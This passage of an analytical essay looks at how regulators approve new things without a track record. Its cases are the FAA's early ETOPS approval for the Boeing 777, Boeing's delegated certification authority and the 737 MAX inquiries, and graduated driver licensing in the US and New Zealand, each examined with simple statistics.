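The FAA called one of them design for reliability. Ordinary rules require an airplane to keep flying safely after an engine stops, so engineers had not treated preventing shutdowns as a major goal. Boeing now had to design the engines and their installation so that faults would not cause shutdowns. It set a "budget" for the shutdown rate and gave each component a maximum share of it.

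Under the "lessons learned" requirement, Boeing had to list the problems with its earlier airplanes and show how the new design avoided them. One commenter objected that a new technology has no history to learn from. The FAA replied that some lessons still apply, such as designing connectors so that mechanics cannot cross them.

The test requirements covered both the engines and the whole airplane. Under "demonstrated reliability", failures during the flight tests had to be similar in type and frequency to those on twins already approved for 180 minutes. If a shutdown required a major redesign, the FAA could delay approval or grant a shorter limit.

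Finally, Boeing had to run a problem tracking system through development and at least the first 250,000 engine-hours of service. The old exposure requirement thus became a period of close monitoring after approval. During that period, Boeing also had to keep an engine of each type on an accelerated endurance test, so that wear problems would appear on it before they appeared on any engine carrying passengers.

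The FAA set no maximum shutdown rate for the tests. A commenter wanted to keep the usual ceiling, but the FAA answered that testing could not produce a statistically meaningful rate. The 777 test program was too short for that, having flown about 3,000 hours, or 6,000 engine-hours, by 1995. Even with no shutdowns, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.5 per 1,000 engine-hours, 25 times the 0.02 ceiling for 180 minutes. Lowering the bound to 0.02 would have taken 150,000 engine-hours without a shutdown.

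The FAA relied on a view of why new engines fail, rather than on statistics. It held that the main causes were basic faults in design or manufacturing, which thorough testing could find, and that random failures mattered much less. On the twins it had already assessed, 99% of the problems that led to shutdowns had occurred within 3,000 cycles, each equivalent to one flight. The FAA concluded that the tests would reveal "virtually all potential causes" of shutdowns.

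That conclusion does not follow from the 99% figure, which describes whole fleets. Suppose a fault stops one engine in 20 within its first 3,000 cycles. A fleet of 100 engines would have about five such failures, but a test of one engine would have a 95% chance of missing the fault.

### What each test could reveal

| Test | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 cycles on the ground with one engine of each type | Wear and fatigue that build up with repeated use | Faults that need cold, thin air, or that affect only some engines |
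| 1,000 flights with each engine type | Failures in takeoff and climb, and errors in maintenance procedures | Faults that develop over hours of cruising, and rare failures |
| Eight diversions of 180 minutes on one engine | Whether the airplane and crew could cope for three hours | How often the remaining engine would fail |

The ground test ran an engine until it was as worn as the most heavily used ones in a fleet that had met the normal service requirement. Because a test stand could not reproduce conditions at altitude, the FAA also wanted that engine, or a similarly worn one, to fly on the test airplane for at least 500 of the 1,000 flights.

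Engines are most likely to shut down early in a flight. The shutdown rate is 6 to 16 times the average during takeoff and 2.5 to 4.5 times the average during the climb. Many short flights therefore gave problems many chances to appear. But only 91 of the 1,000 flights lasted two hours or more, so the test included little of the long, cold cruise in which trapped water can freeze or parts can bind. Norris reported that 90 of the flights simulated United's normal airline operation.

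The eight diversions added up to 24 hours on one engine, as much as the 767 fleet had accumulated in its first five years of ETOPS flights. They showed that a 777 could divert on one engine, but eight successes in eight attempts cannot rule out a 31% chance of failure on each attempt.

The FAA's staff spent 120,000 hours on the 777, about three times as many as on any other airplane, and the early-approval program added nine months to certification.

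### How the A320 helped persuade the FAA

The FAA needed some reason to believe that a new twin could be reliable from the start. It found one in the Airbus A320, the only completely new twin in ETOPS service that regulators had certified since 1985. The A320's early record made it seem a bad example. Four months after it entered service, its rate was 0.14 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, seven times the limit for 180-minute approval. The rate did not fall to 0.02 until the sixteenth month.

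The FAA then counted the shutdowns and found only two in the first two years. If a single shutdown produced the figure of 0.14, the fleet had flown only about 7,000 engine-hours at that point. The rate fell as the fleet flew more hours and the first shutdown dropped out of the rolling average. The FAA concluded that the engine had been reliable all along.

It was right to disregard the early figure. One shutdown in 7,000 hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.007 to 0.66 per 1,000 hours, so a much worse engine could have had the same record after four months. Only years of later service showed the FAA that the A320 was reliable. The A320 was evidence that a new twin could be reliable when it entered service, but it gave the FAA no way to recognize one in advance.

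A commenter argued that no completely new airplane and engine had ever entered service with stable reliability at the 180-minute standard, and that only close relatives of earlier designs had done so. The FAA rejected the distinction, saying the industry had never agreed on how to separate a new engine from a derivative one, and that every jet engine drew on earlier models. DeSantis finds it ironic that the A320 helped Boeing's case, since Airbus was urging the FAA to reject that case.

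### Objections, and a lower limit in Europe

Airbus had sales of its four-engine A340 to protect. According to a trade journal, Airbus also feared that one or two frightening incidents could turn the press and public against all long flights by twin-engine airliners.

Pilots and passenger groups had less to gain commercially, and some criticized early approval. Bob Reich, a United first officer who followed the issue for the Air Line Pilots Association, called it "a pure marketing ploy". Gary Wagner, an Air Canada pilot, asked why anyone would take an airplane to the edge of its limits while the paint was still wet. Richard Livingston, a former FAA official who led an airline passengers' association, said, "No amount of testing can take the place of real life".

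Boeing's managers replied that no twin-engine jetliner had ever had an accident because one engine shut down and the other then failed. They added that 767 engines had shut down only 15 times during the ETOPS portion of more than 312,000 flights. This was good evidence about the 767, which had earned its permission through its record in service, but it did not answer the objection that the 777 had no such record.

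Some critics softened their position. Reich wrote that the goal of early approval would make certification more thorough and the 777 a better airplane. By June 1995, the International Airline Passengers Association said Boeing had satisfied its concerns.

The Joint Aviation Authorities, which represented European regulators, would allow 120 minutes when the 777 entered service, if it met strict requirements much like the FAA's. An airplane with Pratt & Whitney or Rolls-Royce engines could move to 180 minutes after 20,000 engine-hours. One with the General Electric GE90, which did not derive from an existing engine, needed 50,000. The FAA had refused a commenter's request for the same arrangement, saying that its five elements already compensated for the lack of service experience.

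The table shows how much evidence these waits could provide. The last column assumes a poor engine that shuts down 0.1 times per 1,000 hours, five times the maximum rate for 180-minute approval.

| Engine-hours | Upper bound per 1,000 hours if there are no shutdowns | Chance that the poor engine shuts down at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (777 test program) | 0.5 | 45% |
| 20,000 (Europe, derivative engine) | 0.15 | 86% |
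| 50,000 (Europe, new engine) | 0.06 | 99% |
| 250,000 (normal requirement) | 0.012 | Nearly 100% |

Neither European figure was enough to demonstrate a rate of 0.02. But with either one, regulators had a good chance of catching a seriously defective engine while it was still flying within two hours of an airport, and the delay was far shorter than usual.

The FAA approved the Pratt & Whitney version for 180 minutes on May 30, 1995, according to FlightGlobal, eight days before United's first passenger flight. To satisfy its pilots, United voluntarily kept to 120 minutes, the European limit, for the first few months. British Airways dropped its plan to use the 777 on ETOPS routes at first.

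The schedule was tight, and United's simulated airline operation had ended only on May 3. Boeing still completed the tests the FAA had specified, without cutting any to meet the deadline. The FAA's original decision to accept tests in place of experience in service was more doubtful, because the agency itself thought tests could not measure reliability.

### The record in service

None of the 777's three engine types had a shutdown in its first year. The FAA reviewed the later record in the Federal Register (2003), the US government's official journal. The 12-month shutdown rate peaked at 0.018 for Pratt & Whitney, 0.016 for Rolls-Royce and 0.021 for General Electric. General Electric's peak was just above the ceiling and lasted a single month.

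These rates were good, but the FAA had worried during the first two years. It listed 24 engine problems, including cracked housings, a failed bearing and several oil leaks. Some could have caused shutdowns in different circumstances. At least one shutdown resulted from an attempt to improve the engine, when mechanics installing an upgraded oil line left a plastic shipping cap inside it. The same mistake led to another shutdown six weeks later.

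The 3,000-cycle tests had produced evidence of many of these problems. When the manufacturers took the test engines apart, they noted part conditions that later caused shutdowns or diversions, but classed them as minor deviations and did not investigate how they might develop. The FAA found that more thorough inspection and analysis could have revealed most of the early failure types. In 2003 it required manufacturers to take the test engine apart completely and analyze anything abnormal as a possible cause of a shutdown.

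The FAA's review also described an airplane that failed in service after passing its tests. Boeing had asked for similar early approval for a new generation of its 737 without the full flight test, and the FAA did not agree. Boeing still did most of the other work, including the 3,000-cycle test, and in return the FAA agreed to consider 120-minute approval after 15,000 engine-hours instead of 250,000.

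The new 737 fleet passed 15,000 hours in April 1998 without an engine shutdown. The first came on May 9, at about 30,000 hours, before the FAA had finished its assessment. There were five more by the end of July, and the six shutdowns had three separate causes. The shutdown rate peaked at 0.085, well above the 0.05 limit for 120-minute approval. If the FAA had worked faster, it would have approved the airplane just before the first shutdown. Europe's 20,000-hour wait for a derivative engine would also have ended before then. By 50,000 hours, the fleet had had at least two shutdowns. The FAA approved the new 737s after more than 300,000 engine-hours, when the rate had fallen to 0.020.

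The FAA concluded from this that failures in testing can show that a design is unready, but their absence does not show that it is ready. It pointed out that 1,000 test flights could hardly have found problems that 30,000 hours of service had not. So it changed the flight test to demonstrate capability instead of reliability. It dropped the fixed number of flights and asked for long ones, with diversions and cold cruises after exposure to humid weather on the ground.

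The FAA still defended early approval. It now relied most on the problem tracking system, which it called the "catch-all" for flaws that design and testing had missed. The system had worked for the 777 because its fleet was relatively small. The 737 fleet built up flight hours so quickly that new failures appeared before engineers could correct the known ones. How fast a manufacturer adds airplanes therefore affects how well monitoring can make up for a missing record.

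United's 177-minute diversion of March 2003 began when an engine bearing failed on a flight from Auckland to Los Angeles. The crew idled the engine, then shut it down when the oil temperature kept rising. The flight closely resembled the diversions that Boeing had tested in 1995, and the remaining engine ran without trouble. A single success adds little to an estimate of how often a second engine would fail, but it showed that the preparations worked with passengers on board.

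### A first failure that endangered the second engine

The Boeing 787, another long-range twin, also had engine approval before it entered service. In May 2011 the FAA approved the Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 for 330 minutes (Rolls-Royce, 2011). Seven years later the FAA cut the limit to 140 minutes for some of these airplanes, according to AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018).

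The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explained that compressor blades in the engine's Package C version vibrated at high thrust under certain temperatures and altitudes. The airflow pushed the blades at their natural frequency, much as someone pushes a swing in time with its motion. Each spell of vibration added fatigue damage until a blade could crack and break, forcing the crew to shut down the engine.

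On a normal flight, an engine spends little time at its highest thrust. But if the other engine shuts down during the cruise, the crew usually raises the remaining engine to the maximum thrust it can sustain, and a long diversion may keep it there for hours. The first failure could therefore put the second engine in the conditions that damaged its blades. If those blades already had cracks, the engine was even more likely to fail before the airplane could land.

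If the second engine fails at a rate s at diversion thrust, instead of the ordinary rate r, the double-shutdown formula becomes

double shutdowns per flight hour ≈ 2r × sD

Suppose the ordinary shutdown rate, r, is one in 100,000 hours, the 0.01 standard for limits above 180 minutes, and the diversion lasts 5.5 hours. If the rate during the diversion, s, equals r, both engines shut down about once in 900 million flight hours. If diversion thrust makes failure a hundred times more likely, they do so once in 9 million hours. The hundredfold increase is purely illustrative, as the FAA said only that the likelihood would rise significantly. On the same worst-case assumptions, a fleet of 190 airplanes, each flying ten hours a day, would go from one double shutdown about every 1,300 years to one every 13 years.

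The official shutdown rate would hardly change, because engines would spend only about 0.0055% of their total hours on long diversions after the other engine had failed. Even if engines failed at a hundred times the normal rate during those hours, the overall rate would rise only from 0.01 per 1,000 hours to about 0.01006. No practical ceiling on the average rate could detect this, because the dangerous conditions almost never occur until the first engine has failed. Lowering the ceiling would make the first failure rarer, but it would not show that the second had become much more likely.

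The first engine's failure could endanger the second even if the two failures had no shared cause, such as bad fuel.

There had been other warning signs over the previous year. Several Package C engines had failed because of broken blades and seals, and inspectors had found many cracked blades, which led airlines to remove engines early. Removals on the ground do not count as in-flight shutdowns, and the shutdowns that did occur may not have exceeded the limit. If the 380 engines in service each ran ten hours a day, they would accumulate nearly 1.4 million hours a year, and 13 shutdowns would put the rate just below 0.01 per 1,000 hours. Rolls-Royce's investigation of why the blades were failing exposed the problem, and Boeing then reported the investigation to the FAA.

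### Cutting the limit and restoring it

The FAA's order took effect on April 17, 2018. The agency gave airlines three days to revise their flight manuals and skipped the usual period for public comment. It estimated the cost at $85 per airplane, for an hour's work on the manual, and did not include the cost of longer routes. According to ch-aviation, British Airways had to change some of its transatlantic flights.

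Nine days later the FAA replaced the order with a corrected version in the Federal Register (2018). It banned ETOPS flights at three of the engine's thrust ratings and set limits on weight, altitude and temperature for the others. One version of the 787-9 could weigh up to 499,000 pounds at the start of the ETOPS portion of a flight in cool air, but only 422,000 in much warmer air, and less if the forecast included ice. A lighter airplane needs less thrust to stay up on one engine, so the FAA was reducing the strain on that engine during a diversion as well as shortening the diversion.

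The number of airplanes involved is uncertain. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2018) put it at about 262 worldwide, with 21 operators, and only 14 of the airplanes were on the US register. AIN cited 380 engines, enough for 190 twins, and FlightGlobal later put the number of airplanes at about 170.

Airplanes with new or refurbished blades in both engines could keep the full limit for their first 300 flights. Fatigue makes a longer record a reason for less confidence, rather than more as is normal, because each flight can bring an apparently healthy blade closer to breaking. People cannot tell from the number of successful flights how much life a blade has left.

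EASA (2018), the European regulator, also issued a "Removal / De-Pairing" directive for 18 listed Trent 1000 engines. De-pairing means separating suspect engines so that no airplane carries two of them. In January 2019 the FAA extended the flight limits to the older Package B engines, whose vibration was less severe but still unsafe, according to its Federal Register order. No US-registered airplane had these engines at the time.

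The FAA later raised the Package C limit from 140 to 180 minutes, as Rolls-Royce's *Trent 1000 Package C ETOPS improvement* reported in 2019. Airplanes with a redesigned blade could return to 330 minutes without repeated inspections. Rolls-Royce had first installed the new blades in a test engine in June 2018, and regulators approved them late that year. These airplanes therefore regained the full limit on the basis of a redesign and tests, before the new blades had a substantial service record.

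## Boeing's authority to certify its own aircraft

In ETOPS approvals, FAA staff judged the airplanes using data that the companies supplied. But when approving new airliners, the FAA lets the manufacturer's own employees do much of the judging.

The design of a new US airliner needs a type certificate, which the FAA issues once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets the safety rules. Each finished airplane then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA can delegate work for both certificates under a program called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). About 1,500 Boeing employees have represented the FAA under the program while Boeing paid and supervised them.

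Delegation keeps the mandated check but changes who carries it out, so the failures worth counting are approvals that a competent FAA engineer would have refused.

### More delegation, but no measured record

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. Under the older system, it appointed individual engineers, many of them company employees, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The ODA rule of 2005 let experienced companies choose and manage these people themselves, and widened the range of tasks they could approve. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) explains that the FAA had limited staff, airplanes were becoming more complex, and individual engineers were sending the agency's specialists too many questions. The agency intended to delegate well-understood, low-risk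 designs and keep the novel or safety-critical ones for itself.

A company needed significant experience as a delegated organization before it could appoint its own staff. Such experience is closer to elapsed time than to a measured record, because it doesn't show how many of the company's earlier approvals were wrong. The committee's account mentions no maximum error rate or required number of approvals, and nothing comparable to the 250,000 engine-hours of ETOPS.

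The FAA also had trouble measuring errors. By 2012 the Transportation Department's inspector general had found that some FAA offices were not effectively tracking delegated staff who performed poorly. In 2015 the inspector general reported that the FAA's oversight often found minor problems, such as paperwork errors, rather than threats to critical systems.

Delegation kept growing anyway. A 2012 law required the FAA to work with industry on certification problems. A group co-chaired by representatives of the FAA and Boeing then made recommendations, and the FAA responded in part by expanding ODA. It later reorganized its certification service, partly to make approvals faster and more predictable. In February 2017, three unions representing FAA staff objected that the agency had no data to justify the changes. They thought audits after approval were unlikely to catch unsafe features that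 an engineer could have caught beforehand. The unions had an interest in protecting jobs, but the FAA could have answered their first objection by publishing data to support the changes.

FAA leaders did cite the safety record of US airlines. In May 2019 Dan Elwell, the acting administrator, spoke of one death in 90 million flights over ten years. That remarkable record was little evidence of how well delegated approvals worked. Many of the airplanes predated ODA, and a bad design approval could not affect the figures until the new airplane was in service. The figures also excluded the two 737 MAX crashes, because both airlines were foreign.

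The FAA delegated much more of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing at a time when it had evidence of the company's poor compliance. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks (32%). By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, most of them over known problems that the company had failed to correct or had reported late. Boeing settled for $12 million, with up to $24 million more to pay if it broke the terms.

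### What the 737 MAX inquiries found

Two 737 MAX airplanes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. MCAS was new to the 737, and it relied on a single sensor although the airplane carried two. The FAA had at first planned to review the MCAS safety documents itself, but later delegated that review to Boeing.

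The committee documented four cases in which Boeing's delegated staff knew something important and, as far as the committee could tell, did not inform the FAA.

| Year | What delegated staff knew | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Calling MCAS a new function might bring more certification work and pilot training | Planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system |
| 2015–2018 | In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took over 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, and called the result "catastrophic" | Kept its assumptions about how fast pilots would react |
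| 2016 | MCAS could activate repeatedly, and a test pilot had struggled with it | Found no real violation of requirements and made minor adjustments |
| 2017 | An alert that the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the fleet | Continued delivering airplanes |

Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond within four seconds, so the simulator result deserved the FAA's attention. But no rule specifically required the delegated staff to report it, and the committee acknowledged that not all four cases broke FAA rules or guidance. Even an accurate count of violations would therefore have left out some of the most important warnings.

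The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reached a similar conclusion in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. A record of compliance with procedure would therefore have looked good before that fatal crash.

Some of the failures were inside the FAA. In March 2016 Boeing decided to make MCAS more powerful. FAA flight-test staff knew, because the change affected their tests, but did not tell other FAA offices. Within hours of Boeing's decision, FAA officials who were unaware of it agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Less delegation would not necessarily have prevented these failures.

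In a Boeing survey of November 2016, 39% of the delegated staff who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a later survey of the FAA's safety staff, 56% of respondents in the certification service said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff replied, though, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to do so.

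Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases, according to HSToday. In one, Boeing allegedly failed to follow quality-control procedures and pressured delegated staff over an airplane's airworthiness inspection. A 2020 law allows larger fines for such pressure, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

The committee called the FAA's behavior regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote its report, but the inspector general also found that Boeing's ODA structure did not ensure adequate independence. Taking work back from a company does not free a regulator from its influence, and delegation was only one of Boeing's routes to influence the FAA. FAA managers had overruled their own specialists on lightning protection for the 787, and staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately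 influenced the FAA's own simulator tests of pilots' reactions during the MAX's recertification.

### Replies, and the case for delegating

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The House committee took this as evidence that the regulations were inadequate. A Boeing lawyer disputed the committee's account of the 2013 meeting, writing that the participants had agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that the same document limited the name to internal use. Two former leaders of the MAX program said they knew about the pressure survey but did not consider pressure a significant problem.

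The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations and said it had already made substantial progress on reforms, as Shepardson (2021) reported for Reuters. The inspector general still lists two as open. One would change the rule on how the FAA reviews new technology added to an old design, as MCAS was.

Aviation authorities around the world delegate certification work on the grounds that a manufacturer's engineers know the product best and a regulator could never employ enough people to replace them. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had about 45 employees, 24 of them engineers. For each FAA engineer, there were more than 60 Boeing staff doing delegated work.

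That ratio also shows how little the office could check. An FAA-commissioned panel found just two technical staff for each Boeing program, some with limited experience. A regulator that delegates to save staff still needs enough skilled people to recognize a bad approval.

It also needs to be able to remove people who approve things they shouldn't. An engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that, under the old one, engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would. Even then, removal could be slow. In one case, an engineer's appointment ended more than three years after the FAA first had concerns.

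### When the company keeps the record

A company that checks its own work produces both the faults and the record of faults. Suppose each airplane reaches its final inspection with f faults on average, and the inspector finds a share d of them. The record then shows

faults found per airplane = f × d

A figure of 0.2 could come from a good factory with a perfect inspector (f = 0.2, d = 1) or from a factory that produces ten times as many faults with an inspector who misses 90% of them (f = 2, d = 0.1). Nobody can tell which from the record alone, and the company may have reasons to prefer a low detection rate (d).

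The broken sensor alert is an extreme case. DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, wrote in a letter to the inspector general that the alert did not work on more than 80% of 737 MAX airplanes and that Boeing concealed this from the FAA for over a year. During that time, the FAA's record would have contained no reports of the defect.

### Certificates in alternate weeks

The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production quality problems. FAA staff issued them instead. The agency did not end Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) as a whole, and renewed it for three years in 2025.

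The FAA (2025) said that Boeing could again issue certificates for some of these airplanes from September 29, 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. The agency said it had thoroughly reviewed Boeing's production quality, and that the change would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly.

The FAA (2026) announced on July 17 that Boeing could issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 airplanes from July 20. It cited as evidence eight months of "comparable production quality findings" in the weeks when Boeing issued certificates and the weeks when the FAA did. The announcement did not specify how many findings there were, how serious they were, or how close the two sets had to be.

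The alternating weeks still produced much better evidence than full delegation could have done. Airplanes from the same factory should have about the same number of faults in odd weeks as in even ones. Dividing Boeing's findings per airplane by the FAA's therefore cancels out f:

(f × d for Boeing) ÷ (f × d for the FAA) = Boeing's d ÷ the FAA's d

If Boeing's inspectors found half as many faults per airplane as FAA inspectors did, they would most likely be missing half of what the FAA would have caught. If the FAA delegated all inspections to Boeing, the same low count could be mistaken for good workmanship.

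The comparison can detect a difference more easily when faults are common. Boeing was allowed to build 42 of the 737 MAX a month for most of this period, so eight months, for example, would give each side about 168 airplanes. If the FAA found one fault per airplane and Boeing found half as many, the totals would be 168 and 84, a gap far too large to be chance. If the FAA found a fault on one airplane in ten and Boeing again found half as many, the totals would be about 17 and 8, and two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 11% of the time. If a fault occurred on one airplane in 1,000, each side would most likely find none, and the totals would not show whether one side was better at finding it.

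### What equal findings leave out

Two teams can also find the same number of faults because they miss the same ones, so a standard of matching the FAA is only as demanding as the FAA's inspection. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. The FAA was issuing all certificates for the MAX at the time, and its final check had not prevented the accident.

It would help to measure this if both teams inspected some of the same airplanes. Suppose each team finds 20 faults, and 10 of those are found by both. Each team has caught half of what the other found, which suggests there are about 40 faults in total, including 10 that both missed. The true total would be higher if some faults are hard for anyone to see.

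The Alaska accident also supports the FAA's argument for moving its inspectors. A final inspection comes after workers have closed up much of the airplane, so an inspector who watches the assembly may see more. The unions opposed a different change in 2017, when the FAA proposed to rely more on audits after approval.

The fixed schedule was a weakness because Boeing knew in advance which weeks it would certify airplanes itself, and could in principle have delayed an airplane with problems until one of those weeks. Nothing in the FAA's account suggests that it did, but choosing at random who would certify each airplane would have prevented this. Boeing's inspectors also knew that the FAA would compare their findings with its own, and may have been more careful than they will be now.

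The FAA is also letting Boeing build more airplanes. It capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month after the Alaska accident and raised the cap to 42 in 2025. Shepardson (2026) reported in *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* that the agency backed an increase to 47 in May 2026. A factory building 12% more airplanes may make more mistakes, and its inspectors have less time for each airplane unless Boeing hires more of them. Bryan Bedford, the FAA administrator, said the goal had been to make decisions more collaboratively, not to soften the requirements on Boeing.

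The FAA has promised to continue its inspections, audits and monitoring. However, it did not announce that its staff would keep certifying some of the airplanes, which would have continued the comparison. At 42 airplanes a month, a random tenth would be about 50 a year. The agency also didn't specify what findings would make it take back Boeing's authority, although it has now done so twice.

The restored authority covers finished airplanes, and the trial measured how well Boeing checks them. It gives no evidence about delegated design work, which is where the FAA lost track of MCAS. A 737 MAX built exactly to its approved design still had the dangerous software. Design approvals are also much harder to judge by track record, because Boeing finishes hundreds of airplanes a year but a new model only every few years. Ostrower reports in *Boeing and FAA hold final meeting to clear 737 Max 10*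 that in October 2026 the two held their final meeting before approval of the 737 MAX 10.

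## Graduated driver licensing

The FAA could judge an engine on the record of a whole fleet, but a licensing authority has to decide about one person at a time, and a new driver has no record. Graduated driver licensing (GDL) instead takes every novice through the same stages. In most places the restrictions on new drivers end at a set age or after a set time, regardless of how the person has driven.

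### Three stages

The mandated check on learners is that they may drive only with a fully licensed driver in the car. In the restricted stage, novices may drive alone, but usually not late at night or with several young passengers. A full license removes these limits. *Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) explains that people get much better at complex tasks with experience, but this takes time, so novices should practice where a crash is least likely.

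New Zealand adopted graduated licensing in 1987, according to its Ministry of Transport's *Regulatory Impact Statement*. Florida introduced the first US version in 1996, and every state had one by January 2012, according to *The association between graduated driver licensing laws and travel behaviors among adolescents*. That paper puts the crash rate of 16-year-olds, per mile driven, at about four times that of drivers aged 30 to 59. *National Evaluation of Graduated Driver Licensing Programs* (Baker, Chen and Li, 2006) puts it at almost ten times.

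| | California | North Carolina | New Zealand, under 25, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage | 6 months and 50 hours of practice | 12 months | 12 months, or 6 with a course or 60 logged hours |
| Restricted stage | 12 months or until 18 | 6 months or until 18 | 12 months, plus 6 each time the driver gets penalty points |
| No driving alone at night | 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. | 9 p.m. to 5 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. |
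| Passengers | None under 20 | No more than one under 21 | None except close family |

The US columns show the rules as Foss and colleagues described them in 2014. In both states the limits end on a driver's 18th birthday, so someone who starts driving alone a month before turning 18 has one month of restrictions. People who get their first license at 18 or later are exempt. New Zealand's scheme covers new drivers of every age, with shorter periods for those 25 and older.

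### The record behind a fixed period

A fixed period relies on the record of novices as a group, and the data on that record are very good. Foss and colleagues followed 517,440 new drivers in California and more than 1.1 million in North Carolina for three years each. The table below, calculated from their figures, covers people who began driving alone at 16 under GDL. For each half-year, it gives the share of drivers with no earlier crash who had their first one.

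| Months since first driving alone | California | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | 7.6% | 12.3% |
| 6–12 | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| 12–18 | 6.3% | 8.2% |
| 18–24 | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| 24–30 | 4.9% | 6.2% |
| 30–36 | 4.3% | 5.2% |

North Carolina's figures are higher at least partly because it records more minor crashes. In both states the risk falls steadily and does not jump when the limits end, after six months in North Carolina and twelve in California. Novices do not suddenly become safe at any point, so any cutoff is a compromise.

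Some of the decline probably occurs because the most crash-prone drivers tend to have their first crash early and drop out of the count. The remaining group would look safer over time even if nobody improved.

### What one clean year reveals

A year of one person's driving contains very little information about their crash risk. By the rule of three, a year without a crash cannot even rule out a true rate of three crashes a year. This makes it difficult to lift the limits only for people who have driven well, although doing so seems fairer.

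Suppose that an average novice has 0.1 crashes a year and a bad one has 0.3, with crashes falling at random. These rates are assumptions chosen for the example. The chance of a clean year is e^(−0.1), or 90%, for the average novice and e^(−0.3), or 74%, for the bad one. If 100 of every 1,000 novices are bad, a year of driving sorts them like this:

| | Clean year | At least one crash |
|---|---|---|
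| 900 average novices | 814 | 86 |
| 100 bad novices | 74 | 26 |

A rule that held back everyone who crashed would still release 74 of the 100 bad drivers, and most of the drivers it held back would be average. Bad drivers would make up 8.3% of those released, compared with 10% before anyone had driven.

Lengthening the clean record adds evidence slowly. An average novice is e^(0.2), or about 1.22, times as likely as a bad one to have a clean year. This ratio compounds, so a clean record would have to last ln 20 ÷ 0.2, or about 15, years to be 20 times as likely for the average novice.

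Novices crash somewhat more often than the assumed average. Among those who started at 16 under GDL, 14% in California and 21% in North Carolina had a reported crash in their first year. A higher crash rate makes a driver's record more informative, but a licensing authority would still need many years to judge one driver by crashes alone.

### New Zealand replaces a test with a clean record

Places comparable to New Zealand often make novices keep a clean driving record for a minimum time before they get a full license, according to a 2024 briefing that New Zealand's Ministry of Transport (2026) released. New Zealand has instead relied on a second practical test, which is unusual. On January 25, 2027, it will abolish that test for most drivers and start making a full license conditional on the individual's driving record.

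The condition concerns demerit points, which police issue for traffic offenses. According to *Changes to getting a car licence*, from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), a driver on a restricted license who gets points will have to hold it for another six months each time. A driver under 25 who gets points twice would hold the restricted license for two years instead of one.

The ministry makes its case in its *Final Regulatory Impact Statement*, which cites an evaluation from New South Wales, Australia. The evaluation found that a clean record over two years predicted reduced crashes better than an exit test did. This is consistent with the calculation above. In the imaginary group of 1,000, the drivers who crashed in the first year would average about 25% more crashes in the second year than the others. That difference would be clear in a large population, even though most of the drivers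 who crashed are average.

The Australian result only partly supports the change. It concerned two clean years, while New Zealand will require one clean year from drivers under 25 and six clean months from older drivers. The evaluation also found that the record and the test together predicted crashes best, which supports keeping both. However, New South Wales dropped its practical exit test in 2017 because it lacked evidence that the test helped.

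In April 2022 the ministry had advised keeping the test. Its limited analysis of crash data found that drivers who never moved on to a full license had higher odds of a crash causing death or serious injury. A 2019 evaluation found fully licensed drivers 23% less likely to crash than restricted ones. Neither finding shows that the test made anyone safer, because people who complete the licensing process may drive differently from people who don't. The ministry itself made this point about the 2019 figure.

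Offenses are a reasonably common precursor event, since about 20% of restricted drivers have demerit points. But police have to see an offense before they can issue points for it, so someone who drives on empty rural roads may speed for a year without an officer noticing. According to the ministry's *Improving New Zealand's Graduated Driver Licensing System*, infringements from safety cameras currently carry no demerit points, so a driver whom cameras catch repeatedly can still have a clean record. The condition also doesn't account for how much someone drives, so a novice who doesn't drive for a year meets it.

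In February 2026 someone used New Zealand's freedom of information law to ask the ministry why it considered time holding a licence and a lack of enforcement action against the driver reliable signs of competence. The requester also asked about areas with few police. The ministry pointed to its published papers, then released four more documents with parts withheld.

The condition may work better as a deterrent than as a measurement, because a novice who wants a full license has a reason to slow down whether or not the record can identify bad drivers. The ministry gives deterrence as one of its aims. The original proposal would have made a driver restart the restricted stage after any offense, adding up to 18 months. After a public consultation that drew 4,134 responses, the ministry cut the penalty to six months. Some respondents had called the original proposal too harsh, and the ministry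 had heard that it might make drivers give up on the system entirely.

The government wanted cheaper and easier licensing as well as safe drivers. The minister asked for the changes to be ready by July 1, 2026, and the ministry made that date one of its four criteria for comparing options, alongside safety, efficiency and accessibility. Using the deadline as a criterion favors options that are quick to set up. The date later slipped by more than six months.

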